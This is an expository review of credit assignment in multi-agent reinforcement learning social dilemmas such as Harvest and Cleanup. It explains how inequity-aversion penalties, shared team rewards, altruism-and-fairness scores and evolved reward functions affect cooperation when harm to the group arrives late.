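# Credit assignment for delayed collective outcomes in multi-agent social dilemmas

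## Why individual learners miss delayed harm to the group

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused a result. A program learning chess faces this problem when it receives a single reward for winning a game, after dozens of moves have contributed to the win. Researchers call this temporal credit assignment. When several programs learn together, there is also credit assignment across agents, which is the problem of working out how much each program contributed to their joint result.

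The two problems occur together in social dilemmas, where each individual gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. A boat that overfishes sells its catch today, but the stock shrinks for every boat over the following years. Researchers have put learning agents in small video games with this structure, partly to understand human cooperation and partly to build agents that can cooperate. Ordinary agents do badly in these games. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of earlier papers in which self-interested agents, starting from no knowledge, failed to learn cooperation until researchers modified them.

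### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number called a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each available action for a given observation. The policy often starts random, and a learning algorithm adjusts it from experience so that actions with better results become more likely. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish.

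"Better results" cannot just mean the next reward, since a good move may pay off late. The agent instead maximises the expected discounted return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1. Hughes and colleagues set it to 0.99 in their 2025 experiments, which sounds patient. But at 0.99 a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of the same reward now.

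Many agents also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the discounted return from the present situation onward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used an algorithm of this kind (an actor-critic: the actor is the policy, the critic is the value estimate $V$). It scores the action taken in state $s_t$ by

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

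The score is the sum of the next $k$ rewards plus the predicted value of the state the agent then reaches, minus the value predicted at the start. If the score is positive, the action becomes more likely. Harm that comes more than $k$ steps after the action can enter the score only through $V(s_{t+k})$, so the critic must already have learned that the resulting state is a poor one.

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. At each step the game is in some state, all agents act at once, and their joint action and chance determine the next state and a separate reward for each agent. In a partly observed Markov game, each agent sees only part of the state. In the 2018 experiments, each agent saw a 15-by-15 colour image of its surroundings.

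Usually each agent learns independently, from its own observations and its own reward, and treats the others as part of the environment. The environment therefore changes as the other agents learn. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock, but only until the opponent learns to play something else. The same action in the same situation then earns a different reward, even though the rules haven't changed.

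### What makes a game a social dilemma

In a textbook social dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, a 2018 paper on steering learning agents towards cooperation, distinguishes two reasons to defect, greed and fear. Greed is what a player gains by defecting rather than cooperating when the other player cooperates. Fear is the loss a player avoids by defecting rather than cooperating when the other player defects. Chicken involves only greed, Stag Hunt only fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma both.

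In a fishery nobody presses a button marked "cooperate". Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that cooperativeness belongs to whole policies and not to single actions, and introduced games in which agents have to learn the many small movements that add up to one or the other. Their formal treatment covered two players. Hughes and colleagues extended it in 2018 to any number $N$ by means of the Schelling diagram, which plots two curves against $k$, the number of other players who cooperate. One curve, $C(k)$, is the average payoff to a player who cooperates alongside them. The other, $D(k)$, is the payoff to a player who defects. (The paper's own indices switch between counting all cooperators and counting only the others; here $k$ always counts the others.)

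A game with a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting ones is a sequential social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

- Everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect: $C(N-1) > D(0)$.
- A cooperator does better among cooperators than alone among defectors: $C(N-1) > C(0)$.
- Defecting pays more than cooperating either when few others cooperate (fear: $D(k) > C(k)$ for small $k$), or when many do (greed: the same inequality for large $k$), or in both cases.

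A social dilemma is intertemporal if defection is also the best choice in the short run. If the other agents' behavior is held fixed, a defecting policy earns the highest return over a short enough window, though the harm to the group comes later.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Two games have become the usual tests. Each has five players on a two-dimensional grid and runs for 1,000 steps per episode. Players get 1 point for each apple they eat. They can also fine each other by firing a beam. If the beam hits, the user loses 1 point and the target loses 50. If it misses, no one loses points.

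In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. The chance per step that an apple regrows at an empty site depends on how many apples are within two grid moves: 0 with none, 0.005 with one, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more. An empty site in a healthy patch therefore waits about 20 steps for its next apple, while a site with a single neighbouring apple waits about 200. Once players have stripped a whole patch, it stays bare until the episode ends. A player who leaves apples so that the patch can regrow may lose them to another player.

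Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which the selfish act is failing to provide a shared resource, whereas Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which the selfish act is depleting one. In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard, but their growth depends on a river some distance away, where waste builds up with probability 0.5 per step. No apples grow when waste is above a threshold, and training episodes begin with the river already past it. For apples to grow, an agent has to leave the orchard and clean the river, which earns no reward. The 2018 supplement gives the growth rate as 0.125 times the river's saturation with waste, which, read literally, means that apples grow faster in a dirtier river. In the 2025 paper's clearer formula, the chance of growth is 0.03 per step when the river is clean and falls linearly to zero when waste covers 32% of it.

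Nobody can calculate the Schelling curves for games this complicated, so Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or defect and measured the payoffs. In Harvest they prevented some agents from gathering in sparse areas, and in Cleanup they took the cleaning tool away from some. Both games met the conditions for a social dilemma. A 2025 study by Hughes and colleagues also measured human payoffs in Cleanup, with 120 people playing in groups of five under somewhat different settings. Players ate 372 apples on average in groups where everyone cooperated and 110 where everyone defected. A lone cooperator ate 150 and a lone defector 466. Greed therefore gives players a reason to defect, because a lone defector eats more than a member of a fully cooperative group. Fear does not, because when nobody else cleans, a player who cleans still eats more than one who doesn't. The researchers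 classified players as cooperators or defectors afterwards, by how much they had cleaned, so these are observed averages and not the result of assigning people to roles.

To describe how a group fares, most papers use measures that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) defined in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, a study of a forerunner of Harvest. Write $R^i$ for the total reward of agent $i$ over an episode. Collective return is the sum of all the $R^i$. (Both papers print it divided by the length of the episode, which changes the scale and not the ranking.) Fines count towards it, so each hit takes 51 points off, and a group can eat plenty of apples and still score badly. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' index of inequality:

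$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}.$$

Equality is 1 when all five players earn the same and 0.2 when one player earns everything. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that collects rewards steadily over 1,000 steps scores about 500, while one that collects steadily but exhausts the supply in the first 200 steps scores about 100.

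Equality can be high because everyone is equally poor, and sustainability can be high because the group ate very little but ate it late, so the measures need to be read together. Because they all measure behaviour, an agent that has linked its harvesting to the later shortage can score the same as one that avoids the patch for an unrelated reason.

### One stripped site

The calculation that follows is an illustration built on the Harvest rules; it comes from none of the papers. Suppose a player takes an apple and thereby ends regrowth at a site that would have yielded 0.05 apples a step for another 500 steps. The group loses $0.05 \times 500 = 25$ apples. If the five players would have split them evenly, the culprit's own part of the loss is 5. Those 5 apples, however, would have trickled in at 0.01 a step, and at a discount factor of 0.99 they are worth

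$$0.01 \times (0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{500}) \approx 0.98.$$

The apple in hand is worth 1. An agent that had worked all this out correctly would still eat it, by a hair.

That result depends on both sharing and discounting. If the agent owned the site, it would lose all 25 apples, worth about 4.9 after discounting, which is far more than the 1 apple it gains. If it shared the site but did not discount, its fifth of the loss would be 5 apples, still more than its gain. The calculation also overstates the benefit of restraint because it assumes that the others would leave the site alone. If a neighbour strips the site ten steps later, holding back saves almost nothing. Perolat and colleagues argue that agents keep taking as long as their share of the group's loss is smaller than their own gain, and that even an agent that understands this cannot change the outcome by its own restraint.

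Their experiments show how much sharing the loss matters. A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably. A group on a larger map did worse as it learned. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents acted mostly at random and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. The difference between the maps may explain part of the contrast between one agent and many, but the group's decline happened on a single map.

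The group's harvest later recovered to slightly above its starting level because agents learned to shoot their competitors. In this version of the game, a beam removed its target from play for 25 steps instead of fining it, so the shooting left fewer agents harvesting at any one time. This recovery did not require any agent to connect eating with depletion. In another run, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It drove the others out of a small territory and harvested there sustainably, as one would expect when an agent that spares apples can harvest the ones that grow later.

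*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of the effect of discounting. Two players share an environment that can collapse into a degraded state, and each defector adds 0.1 to the chance of collapse per step. With a discount factor below 0.7, the players end up defecting from any starting point, and above 0.85 they end up cooperating from any starting point. Between those values, the outcome depends on where they start. The model replaces noisy learners with equations that average out chance, so the result does not depend on whether an agent can detect the harm. The thresholds do not carry over to Harvest, where they would make a discount factor of 0.99 look very safe. In the two-player model, a lone defector causes collapse after ten steps on average and each player bears the full damage, whereas Harvest spreads the loss over hundreds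 of steps and divides it by five.

Even if the site were worth twice as much, so that sparing it was in the agent's interest, the agent would still have to learn this from experience, and random regrowth makes the effect hard to detect. As another illustration, if a map had 100 independent sites like the one above, one player's share of the harvest over 500 steps would average 500 apples, and random regrowth alone would move it up or down by about 22. Not sparing one site would lower that share by only 5. Telling this loss apart from chance with any confidence would take about 150 episodes in which the agent spares the site and 150 in which it doesn't. All five players' policies would have to stay fixed during those episodes, but they change because every player is learning.

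A good critic would shorten the delay, since it could lower its value estimate as soon as a bare patch appeared. But it has to learn that bare patches have low value from the same noisy returns, and the patch may be outside the agent's window by the time it matters. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, cite an older result in which independent learners could not distinguish a partner's exploration from randomness in the environment, even in a game with two players, three actions each and no changing state.

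Hughes and colleagues group these difficulties under two headings, collective action and temporal credit assignment. Keeping them apart helps when judging a remedy, because a new reward that adds an immediate penalty of more than 1 for eating the apple will stop the agent from eating it, whether or not the agent has become any better at predicting what happens to the site.

### Why not pay everyone the group's total?

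If the problem is that each agent bears only a fifth of the loss, one solution is to give every agent the sum of all rewards. In principle this works, because an agent that strips the site then gains 1 but loses the full 25 apples, worth about 4.9 after discounting.

A shared reward also rewards each agent for what the others did. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that agents cannot tell from a single team reward whose action produced it. Maisonhaute and colleagues give an example in which two agents collect resources for a shared reward. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it just as agent B picks one up elsewhere. The shared reward rises by 1, so A's learning algorithm reinforces walking away.

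Sunehag and colleagues call this a spurious reward, one that comes from teammates' behaviour the agent could not see. They also describe a different failure, the lazy agent. In their example, two football players learn from the goals their team scores, and one gets better at shooting first. The team then does worse whenever the weaker player shoots, so that player learns not to shoot and never improves. In their own experiments, they saw one active agent and one idle agent when a central learner controlled both. Later papers use the term more loosely. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023), a lazy agent is one that contributes nothing and still collects the reward for what the others achieved.

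More agents make this worse, because a larger share of each agent's reward is unrelated to its own actions. In the illustration with 100 sites, chance moves one player's harvest by about 22 apples and the group's total by about 49. The stripped site is still easier to detect in the group's total, because the visible loss grows from 5 apples to 25, which is more than the noise grows. For nearly everything else an agent has to learn, such as walking to a better patch for one extra apple, the gain stays the same while the noise more than doubles.

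Hughes and colleagues dismiss team reward as ineffective, citing the lazy agent problem. They add that an agent may have no access to others' rewards, that agents trained this way adapt too closely to their particular partners, and that rewarding agents for the group total assumes away the question of how self-interested individuals come to cooperate. These objections are reasonable, but the evidence for the first comes from two-player tasks with a common goal, which are quite different from Harvest. Hughes and colleagues also obtained the cooperators for their Cleanup diagram by adding a small group reward for the agents that could still clean, so some team reward can help. But it can't show an agent which part of the total it caused, and working that out gets harder with every agent added.

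Du and colleagues note that individual rewards are easier to learn from than a shared team reward, but games that use them have many stable outcomes that are bad for everyone. Much of the work since 2018 tries to combine the advantages of both. In one approach, each agent keeps its individual reward and also computes an intrinsic reward, such as a penalty for getting ahead of the others, that reacts early to something connected with the later harm. Another approach starts from the team's reward and looks for a formula to divide it among the agents.

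## Guilt and envy as early signals of later harm

An agent that defects in Harvest or Cleanup gets ahead of the others long before the group suffers. In Harvest, it strips a patch and holds more apples than its neighbours within a few steps. In Cleanup, it eats in the orchard while others clean the river without reward. Hughes et al. (2018) penalised agents for this early inequality to discourage behaviour that harms the group much later.

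### Two penalties from economics

The penalties come from a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. If $r_1, \dots, r_N$ are the payoffs of $N$ players, the utility of player $i$ is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\Big(\alpha_i \sum_{j:\, r_j > r_i} (r_j - r_i) + \beta_i \sum_{j:\, r_j < r_i} (r_i - r_j)\Big).$$

The first sum measures how far the richer players are ahead of player $i$, and the second how far player $i$ is ahead of the poorer ones. Economists call these disadvantageous and advantageous inequity aversion. Hughes and colleagues also call them envy and guilt, which are easier to keep apart. Both are terms in a reward function, and the method doesn't require agents to feel anything.

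In a group of five players, player $i$ has 10 points, two others have 12 and two have 4. Averaged over the four others, player $i$ is behind by $(2+2)/4 = 1$ and ahead by $(6+6)/4 = 3$. With an envy weight $\alpha$ of 0.8 and a guilt weight $\beta$ of 0.4, player $i$'s utility is $10 - 0.8 - 1.2 = 8$.

Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, so that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. The evidence on this is mixed. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and found that the agents did best with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a far more lopsided pair than any in the example.

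### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The formula assumes that each player receives one reward, all at the same moment. In a video game, one player may eat an apple at step 10 and a second player may eat one at step 12. If an agent compared only the rewards of the current step, the first player would seem ahead at step 10 and behind at step 12, even though both have eaten one apple by then.

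Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each player $j$ a running total that fades with time, called a trace:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is a second number that sets how quickly old rewards fade. The agent then learns from

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{1}{N-1}\Big(\alpha_i \sum_{j:\, e_j^t > e_i^t} (e_j^t - e_i^t) + \beta_i \sum_{j:\, e_j^t < e_i^t} (e_i^t - e_j^t)\Big).$$

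The first term is the extrinsic reward and the rest is the intrinsic reward. The guilt term in the published equation mistakenly has the index $j$ on both traces, so it compares player $j$ with itself. It should compare the agent's own trace with the other player's, as it does in *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026).

The text of the 2018 paper gives no value for $\lambda$. Demir and colleagues use 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.99, so a trace shrinks by about 11% per step. An apple loses half its weight in the comparison after 6 steps and nine tenths after 20. In Harvest, the loss from a stripped site builds up over hundreds of steps, so the traces mostly reflect who has eaten recently and contain almost no information about that loss.

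They also require information that ordinary agents don't have. Each agent sees the trace of every player at every step, including players outside its view of the map.

### How the penalties reach a defector in time

Guilt penalizes the defector directly. When a guilty agent eats while others go without, its trace rises above theirs and the penalty begins on the same step. The learning algorithm therefore gets a signal against eating without having to link it to consequences hundreds of steps later.

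Envy discourages defection through a second agent, which is penalised when a defector pulls ahead and can reduce the penalty by fining the defector. Suppose the defector's trace is 10 points above the envious agent's, and the other three players are well below both. With $\alpha = 5$, the envious agent loses $\frac{5}{4} \times 10 = 12.5$ points on that step. If it successfully fines the defector, it loses 1 point but takes 50 off the defector's trace, which removes the penalty entirely. The defector loses 50 points of extrinsic reward soon after taking the apples, so it has a reason to stop even if it has no concern for fairness.

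Hughes and colleagues describe both mechanisms as an "early warning system". They also suggest that the penalties protect cooperation while agents explore. An agent that has learned to cooperate will be bad at defecting at first, and if its early attempts earn little reward, even a small penalty can make defecting worse than continuing to cooperate.

However, guilt and envy signal inequality, which only sometimes accompanies harm. An agent gets ahead whether it picks apples quickly in a dense patch, where they grow back, or takes the last apple from a sparse one. If all five players strip the map at the same speed, nobody is ahead, so both penalties stay at zero while the stock collapses.

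### What the groups did

In Cleanup, five guilty agents earned a much higher collective return than five ordinary ones. They divided the labour, with two agents cleaning large amounts of waste throughout. Hughes and colleagues attribute the improvement to guilty agents being able to reduce their penalty by cleaning, which makes apples grow for others to eat. This signal is slower than the one for eating, because the gap closes only after the waste is gone, apples have grown, and somebody has eaten them. Guilt therefore shortens the delay in this game without removing it.

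Envy did not help in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine a player who stays in the orchard, which makes staying less attractive. But the fine doesn't make cleaning the river more attractive, so the player still has to learn to clean.

The ranking reversed in Harvest, where envy improved collective return, apples eaten and sustainability much more than guilt did. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than ordinary ones on these measures. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to noise, since the guilt penalty depends on the exact positions of apples, which change quickly. One envious agent among five was enough for the larger improvement, whereas guilt needed a large share of guilty agents in the group. This is because an envious agent's fines change the extrinsic reward of everyone it hits, while a guilt penalty changes only the behaviour of the agent that has it.

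Each fine lowers the group's total score by 51 points, and Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient. They compare it to laboratory experiments in which people also spend heavily on punishing one another. The group still scored higher than ordinary agents, so the apples saved outweighed the fines, but a method that prevented overharvesting without fines would leave far more for everyone.

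Some smaller games show what the penalties do when there is no later harm to prevent. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, the preprint of the same study, describe three of them, modelled on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Two agents sit in separate rooms and one of them has a button:

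- In Dictate apples, all the apples start in one room, and the agent there can send those it has not yet eaten to the other room.
- In Give apples, the agent with twice as many apples can create more for the other at no cost to itself.
- In Take apples, the agent with half as many can destroy the other's remaining apples and gains nothing by it.

Ordinary agents had no reason to press any of these buttons and showed no tendency to do so. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often in the first two games, even where pressing could only lower their own extrinsic reward. Envious agents destroyed the other agent's apples in the third game. No shared stock is at risk in these games, so better foresight can't explain the behaviour. The penalties changed what the agents were trying to achieve, and presumably did the same in Harvest and Cleanup. The next experiment tested whether the penalties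 had any further effect there.

### Delivering the penalty late

Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues (2018) make the stronger claim in the title of a related version of the work, *Inequity aversion improves credit assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They argue that inequity aversion helps agents deal with the delay between free riding and the harm it does to the group.

To test this, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties but changed nothing else. They still computed the intrinsic reward by comparing the agent's trace with the others' traces, but passed it to the learning algorithm some steps later. They tested guilt in Cleanup, measuring collective return, and envy in Harvest, measuring apples eaten. The benefit disappeared in both games.

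The comparison between delayed and prompt penalties is the best evidence in the study, because it separates the timing of the penalty from its content. A guilty agent loses about as many points for getting ahead whether the penalty is delayed or prompt. The delayed version should therefore have worked nearly as well if all that mattered was how much agents disliked inequality over a whole episode. Similarly, an envious agent penalised some time after a neighbour overharvests has little basis for connecting the penalty with that neighbour, and the fines it issues no longer arrive when the overharvesting happens.

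The same result shows that the intrinsic reward makes the task easier rather than making the agents better at temporal credit assignment. The agents could not learn from a late penalty, even one designed to be informative. The intrinsic reward helps by placing a penalty close enough to the action for an ordinary learning algorithm to link the two.

The failure could still have several explanations. One is that delay also weakens the penalty. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 100 steps late counts for only 37% of its original size when the agent decides whether to eat. The text does not give the length of the delays, so it is unclear how much discounting contributes to the failure. Enlarging the late penalty to offset the discount would separate this contribution from the delay's other effects.

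A late penalty can also discourage the wrong behavior. If a guilty agent eats several apples but receives the penalty only later, while cleaning the river, it may learn to avoid cleaning. Agents with delayed guilt might then fail because the late signal is harmful, not because they lack a useful one. Another useful comparison would be a prompt penalty unrelated to fairness, such as a fixed penalty for eating in sparse patches. If it worked as well as guilt, inequality would matter only as a convenient trigger for a prompt penalty.

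The experiment also can't show whether agents trained with an immediate penalty ever learn that stripped patches stay bare. Researchers could test this by placing a trained agent alone in Harvest. Its guilt penalty would have no effect because there would be nobody to get ahead of, so any remaining restraint would have to come from habit or from what it had learned about regrowth. Researchers could also check whether the agent's value estimate falls when it strips a patch. Without such a test, avoiding the penalty is enough to explain the agents' behavior.

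### How many cooperators guilt requires

A short calculation suggests one reason why guilt, as Hughes and colleagues report, needs a large share of the group to work. It considers only the short term, before the damage from defection has arrived. Let a defector earn $d$ and a cooperator earn $c$, with $d > c$, and let $x$ of the $N$ players cooperate. A defector is ahead of each cooperator by $d - c$ and level with the other defectors. If its guilt weight is $a$, its utility is

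$$d - a\,\frac{x}{N}\,(d - c).$$

A cooperator is ahead of nobody, so without envy its utility is just $c$. Cooperation is better when

$$c > d - a\,\frac{x}{N}\,(d - c), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a\,\frac{x}{N}\,(d-c) > d-c.$$

Dividing both sides by $d - c$ leaves

$$\frac{x}{N} > \frac{1}{a}.$$

Suppose five players face $d = 3$ and $c = 1$, and the guilt weight is 2. The condition requires more than half of them to cooperate. With three cooperators, a defector's utility is $3 - 2 \times 0.6 \times 2 = 0.6$, which is less than the cooperator's 1. With two, it is $3 - 2 \times 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$, and defection is better again. (Dividing by $N$ is a simplification, since the utility formula averages over the other $N-1$ players. Counting three or two cooperators among the four others gives 0 and exactly 1, so the agent still needs three before cooperation is strictly better.)

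The size of the temptation cancels out because the guilty agent's lead over a cooperator is exactly what it gained by defecting. For the same reason, a guilt weight of 1 or less can never make cooperation better in the short term, even if everyone else cooperates. This is awkward because the model comes from economics, and *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) restricts the guilt weight to values below 1 when using the Fehr-Schmidt formula. The limit makes sense there, since a player with a higher weight would gain by throwing away money whenever it was ahead of everyone.

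In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a guilt weight below 1 can be enough to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. The defector gains 2 by defecting but ends up 5 ahead, so any guilt weight above 0.4 makes cooperation better. Now suppose the victim's loss comes later. At first the defector has 5 and the victim still has 3, so the lead is only 2, the same as the gain, and the guilt weight has to exceed 1. The weight has to be larger in an intertemporal dilemma because the short-term difference in payoffs doesn't yet include the harm.

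A guilt weight of 0.05 can still have an effect because the traces enlarge it. An apple stays in the agent's trace after it has been eaten, so the agent receives the penalty for that apple again on every following step. With the settings of Demir and colleagues, the repeated penalties add up to about 9.2 times the first one, or 8.5 times after discounting. If the agent stays ahead of everyone, a weight of 0.05 then acts like 0.42, which is still too small to outweigh the apple. The figure rises quickly if the trace fades more slowly, and would be about 2.5 if $\lambda$ were 1. The effective strength of guilt in the 2018 experiments therefore depends heavily on $\lambda$, whose value is missing from the text.

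The threshold also can't explain why a group of two cleaners and three eaters is stable. A cleaner who considers quitting sees one cooperator among the four others, so by this reasoning it keeps cleaning only if its guilt weight is above 4. An eater sees two cooperators among the four others, so it would start cleaning at any weight above 2. Guilt strong enough to keep the cleaners at the river would therefore bring the eaters there too, so something else must maintain the division. The cleaners may have learned that their own apples depend on a clean river, or they may have practised cleaning so much that they harvest badly. The first would be real learning about a delayed effect, but the experiments do not distinguish the two.

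### Exploitation, unequal players and hand-set weights

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that others can exploit guilty agents, because a selfish agent can take what a guilty one leaves. One conference reviewer of the paper asked whether this makes guilt a bad idea whenever the designer controls only some of the agents, and why a designer who controls all of them wouldn't train them on the joint reward instead. A second reviewer doubted that the results would extend beyond a few selected games and settings. After reading the reply, this reviewer adjusted the score and did not raise the same objection to the general idea.

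Experiments by Demir and colleagues support part of that doubt. The researchers kept the rules of the dilemma but gave agents unequal rewards. In one version of Harvest with ten agents, five received 0.5 points per apple and five received 1.5. An agent on the lower rate falls behind even if it behaves exactly like the others, so a gap in reward is no longer evidence that anyone has defected. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the apples to the high-reward ones.

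That outcome is odd, because each apple they ate would have narrowed the gap and reduced their penalty. With the envy weight of 3 used in these experiments, a low-reward agent that ate at the same rate as everyone else would lose about 30 times as much to envy as it earned from apples. Most of that penalty would vary with what the five richer agents did, and this variation plausibly obscured the small part that the agent could influence. A shared team reward has the same problem, and intrinsic rewards that depend on everyone's income partly reintroduce it.

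Demir and colleagues found another perverse effect with a related method that rewards agents for earning about as much as the others on average. Low-reward agents apparently aimed their beams at high-reward ones, since removing a high-reward agent reduces inequality. To correct this, the researchers compared each agent's trace with the range of its own earlier traces, so that an agent counts as doing well or badly relative to its own past. They also set a separate weight for each type of agent and let agents exchange estimates of the others' traces when they met. Both types then harvested more sustainably and fought less, and because of the exchange, agents no longer needed to see everyone's rewards at all times. But the new method has more weights than the old one, and the researchers chose them by hand.

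Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge as a limit that they set the weights by hand, and they left open whether evolution could find such preferences instead. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to measure the guilt weight in people. They used data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes for themselves and sometimes also for a partner, and rated their happiness along the way. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more unhappy participants were about a partner's bad outcome when they had made the choice themselves, and obtained a weight of 1.118.

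Agents trained with this weight chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%. With a weight of 1, they chose it 39.8% of the time, and with no guilt, 10.1%. The close match is limited evidence because the standard error of the estimated weight is 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are compatible with either no guilt or a great deal of it. Each condition also used only one training run. As Mehta and Shah point out, the harm in this task immediately follows the choice, so the experiment does not test delayed credit assignment.

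### Scoring actions by everyone's future

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, change the direction of the comparison. (Their paper has a 2022 conference reference but appeared online in July 2026.) They object that traces look backward, at rewards agents have already received. They score an action by what everyone earns afterwards. For two agents with positive returns, the score is

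$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $R$ is the discounted return from that step onward. Here $\alpha$ has a new meaning: it is the weight an agent puts on its own return, so a lower value means more altruism. The number $\rho$ controls fairness. At 1 the score is a plain weighted sum, and the lower it goes, the more the score depends on the worse-off agent. (Wei and colleagues describe $\rho = 0$ as indifference to inequality, but in this formula that is $\rho = 1$.)

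They chose $\alpha = 0.3$, so each agent weights its partner's return more than twice as heavily as its own. Without a concern for fairness, an agent would prefer getting 0 while its partner gets 20 (a score of 14) to both getting 10 (a score of 10). At $\rho = 0.2$, the value used in Cleanup, equal shares still score 10 but giving everything away scores only about 3.4, so the concern for fairness keeps altruism from leading one agent to give everything to the other.

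The main test was a harder two-agent version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Wei and colleagues compared their method with selfish agents, agents that received the average of both rewards, and inequity-averse agents, and ran each method ten times. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

| Method | Reward per step, both agents | Equality | Runs in which both cleaned |
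|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |
| Average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |

The agents with the average reward spent almost as much time cleaning as the altruistic and fair ones, but one agent did all the cleaning while the other ate. Sharing the work produced much more food for the same effort. With a beam that always worked, the advantage was smaller, and both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for inequity aversion.

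In Harvest, the new method collected 0.72 points per step, the average reward 0.58, selfish agents 0.49 and inequity aversion 0.43. These figures come from a single random seed, so the order of the last two means little. Selfish agents scored 0.99 for equality, which is almost perfect, while using up the apples. Both agents were depleting them at the same speed, so there would have been almost no inequality to trigger guilt or envy.

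A score based on future returns includes the later shortage, whereas a trace doesn't, but this difference can't explain the gain over the average-reward baseline. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$ turns the formula into the average of the two agents' future returns, which is what the baseline agents were trained to maximise. Their score therefore also included the later shortage, yet they did far worse in Cleanup. The gain must come from the greater weight on the partner and from the concern for fairness, both of which change the agents' objective.

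The comparison with inequity aversion is also uneven. Wei and colleagues tested two agents, while the 2018 study tested five. They also describe the older method as comparing rewards at the previous time step. If they meant that literally, their version lacked the traces that let the original method compare rewards received at different times.

Varying the altruism and fairness coefficients separately showed that they have different effects. In Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning, while more fairness spread the cleaning more evenly without changing the total amount. In Harvest, more altruism prevented the decline in the group's harvest, and fairness made no clear difference except at an extreme setting.

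The score counts everything the partner earns later, including rewards that the agent did nothing to bring about. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards slow learning, and their agents did improve more slowly than the others. The problem grows with group size, but they tested five agents only when varying fairness in Harvest. Their agents also rarely fined anyone, so they lack the defence against free riders that made a single envious agent effective. The coefficients still came from a search in each game, and the best value of $\rho$ was 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest.

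## Evolving a reward function from the group's success

Hughes and colleagues found the weights for guilt and envy by trying a grid of values, and Wei and colleagues searched for theirs separately in each game, but both groups chose the formula themselves. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used evolution to find the reward function. They kept a population of candidate reward functions, let groups of agents learn from them, and copied the candidates whose groups earned the most. Each agent still learns from rewards that arrive within a few steps, but the selection of reward functions depends on everything the group earns until the episode ends.

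### Where rewards come from

The idea started with the question of where animals' rewards come from, since animals aren't given a reward function as reinforcement learning algorithms are. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) proposed that evolution selects rewards that increase fitness, or reproductive success. An animal can't learn from its number of descendants, because that number comes far too late. It learns from hunger, pain and curiosity, which evolution kept because animals that learned from them left more descendants.

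Singh and colleagues turned this into a definition. Take a learning agent $A$, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions, and a range of environments. Give the agent a reward function $r$, let it learn for a whole lifetime in an environment $E$, and write $h$ for the history of that lifetime. A separate fitness function $F$ gives the history a score. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score:

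$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\, \mathbb{E}_{h}\,[F(h)].$$

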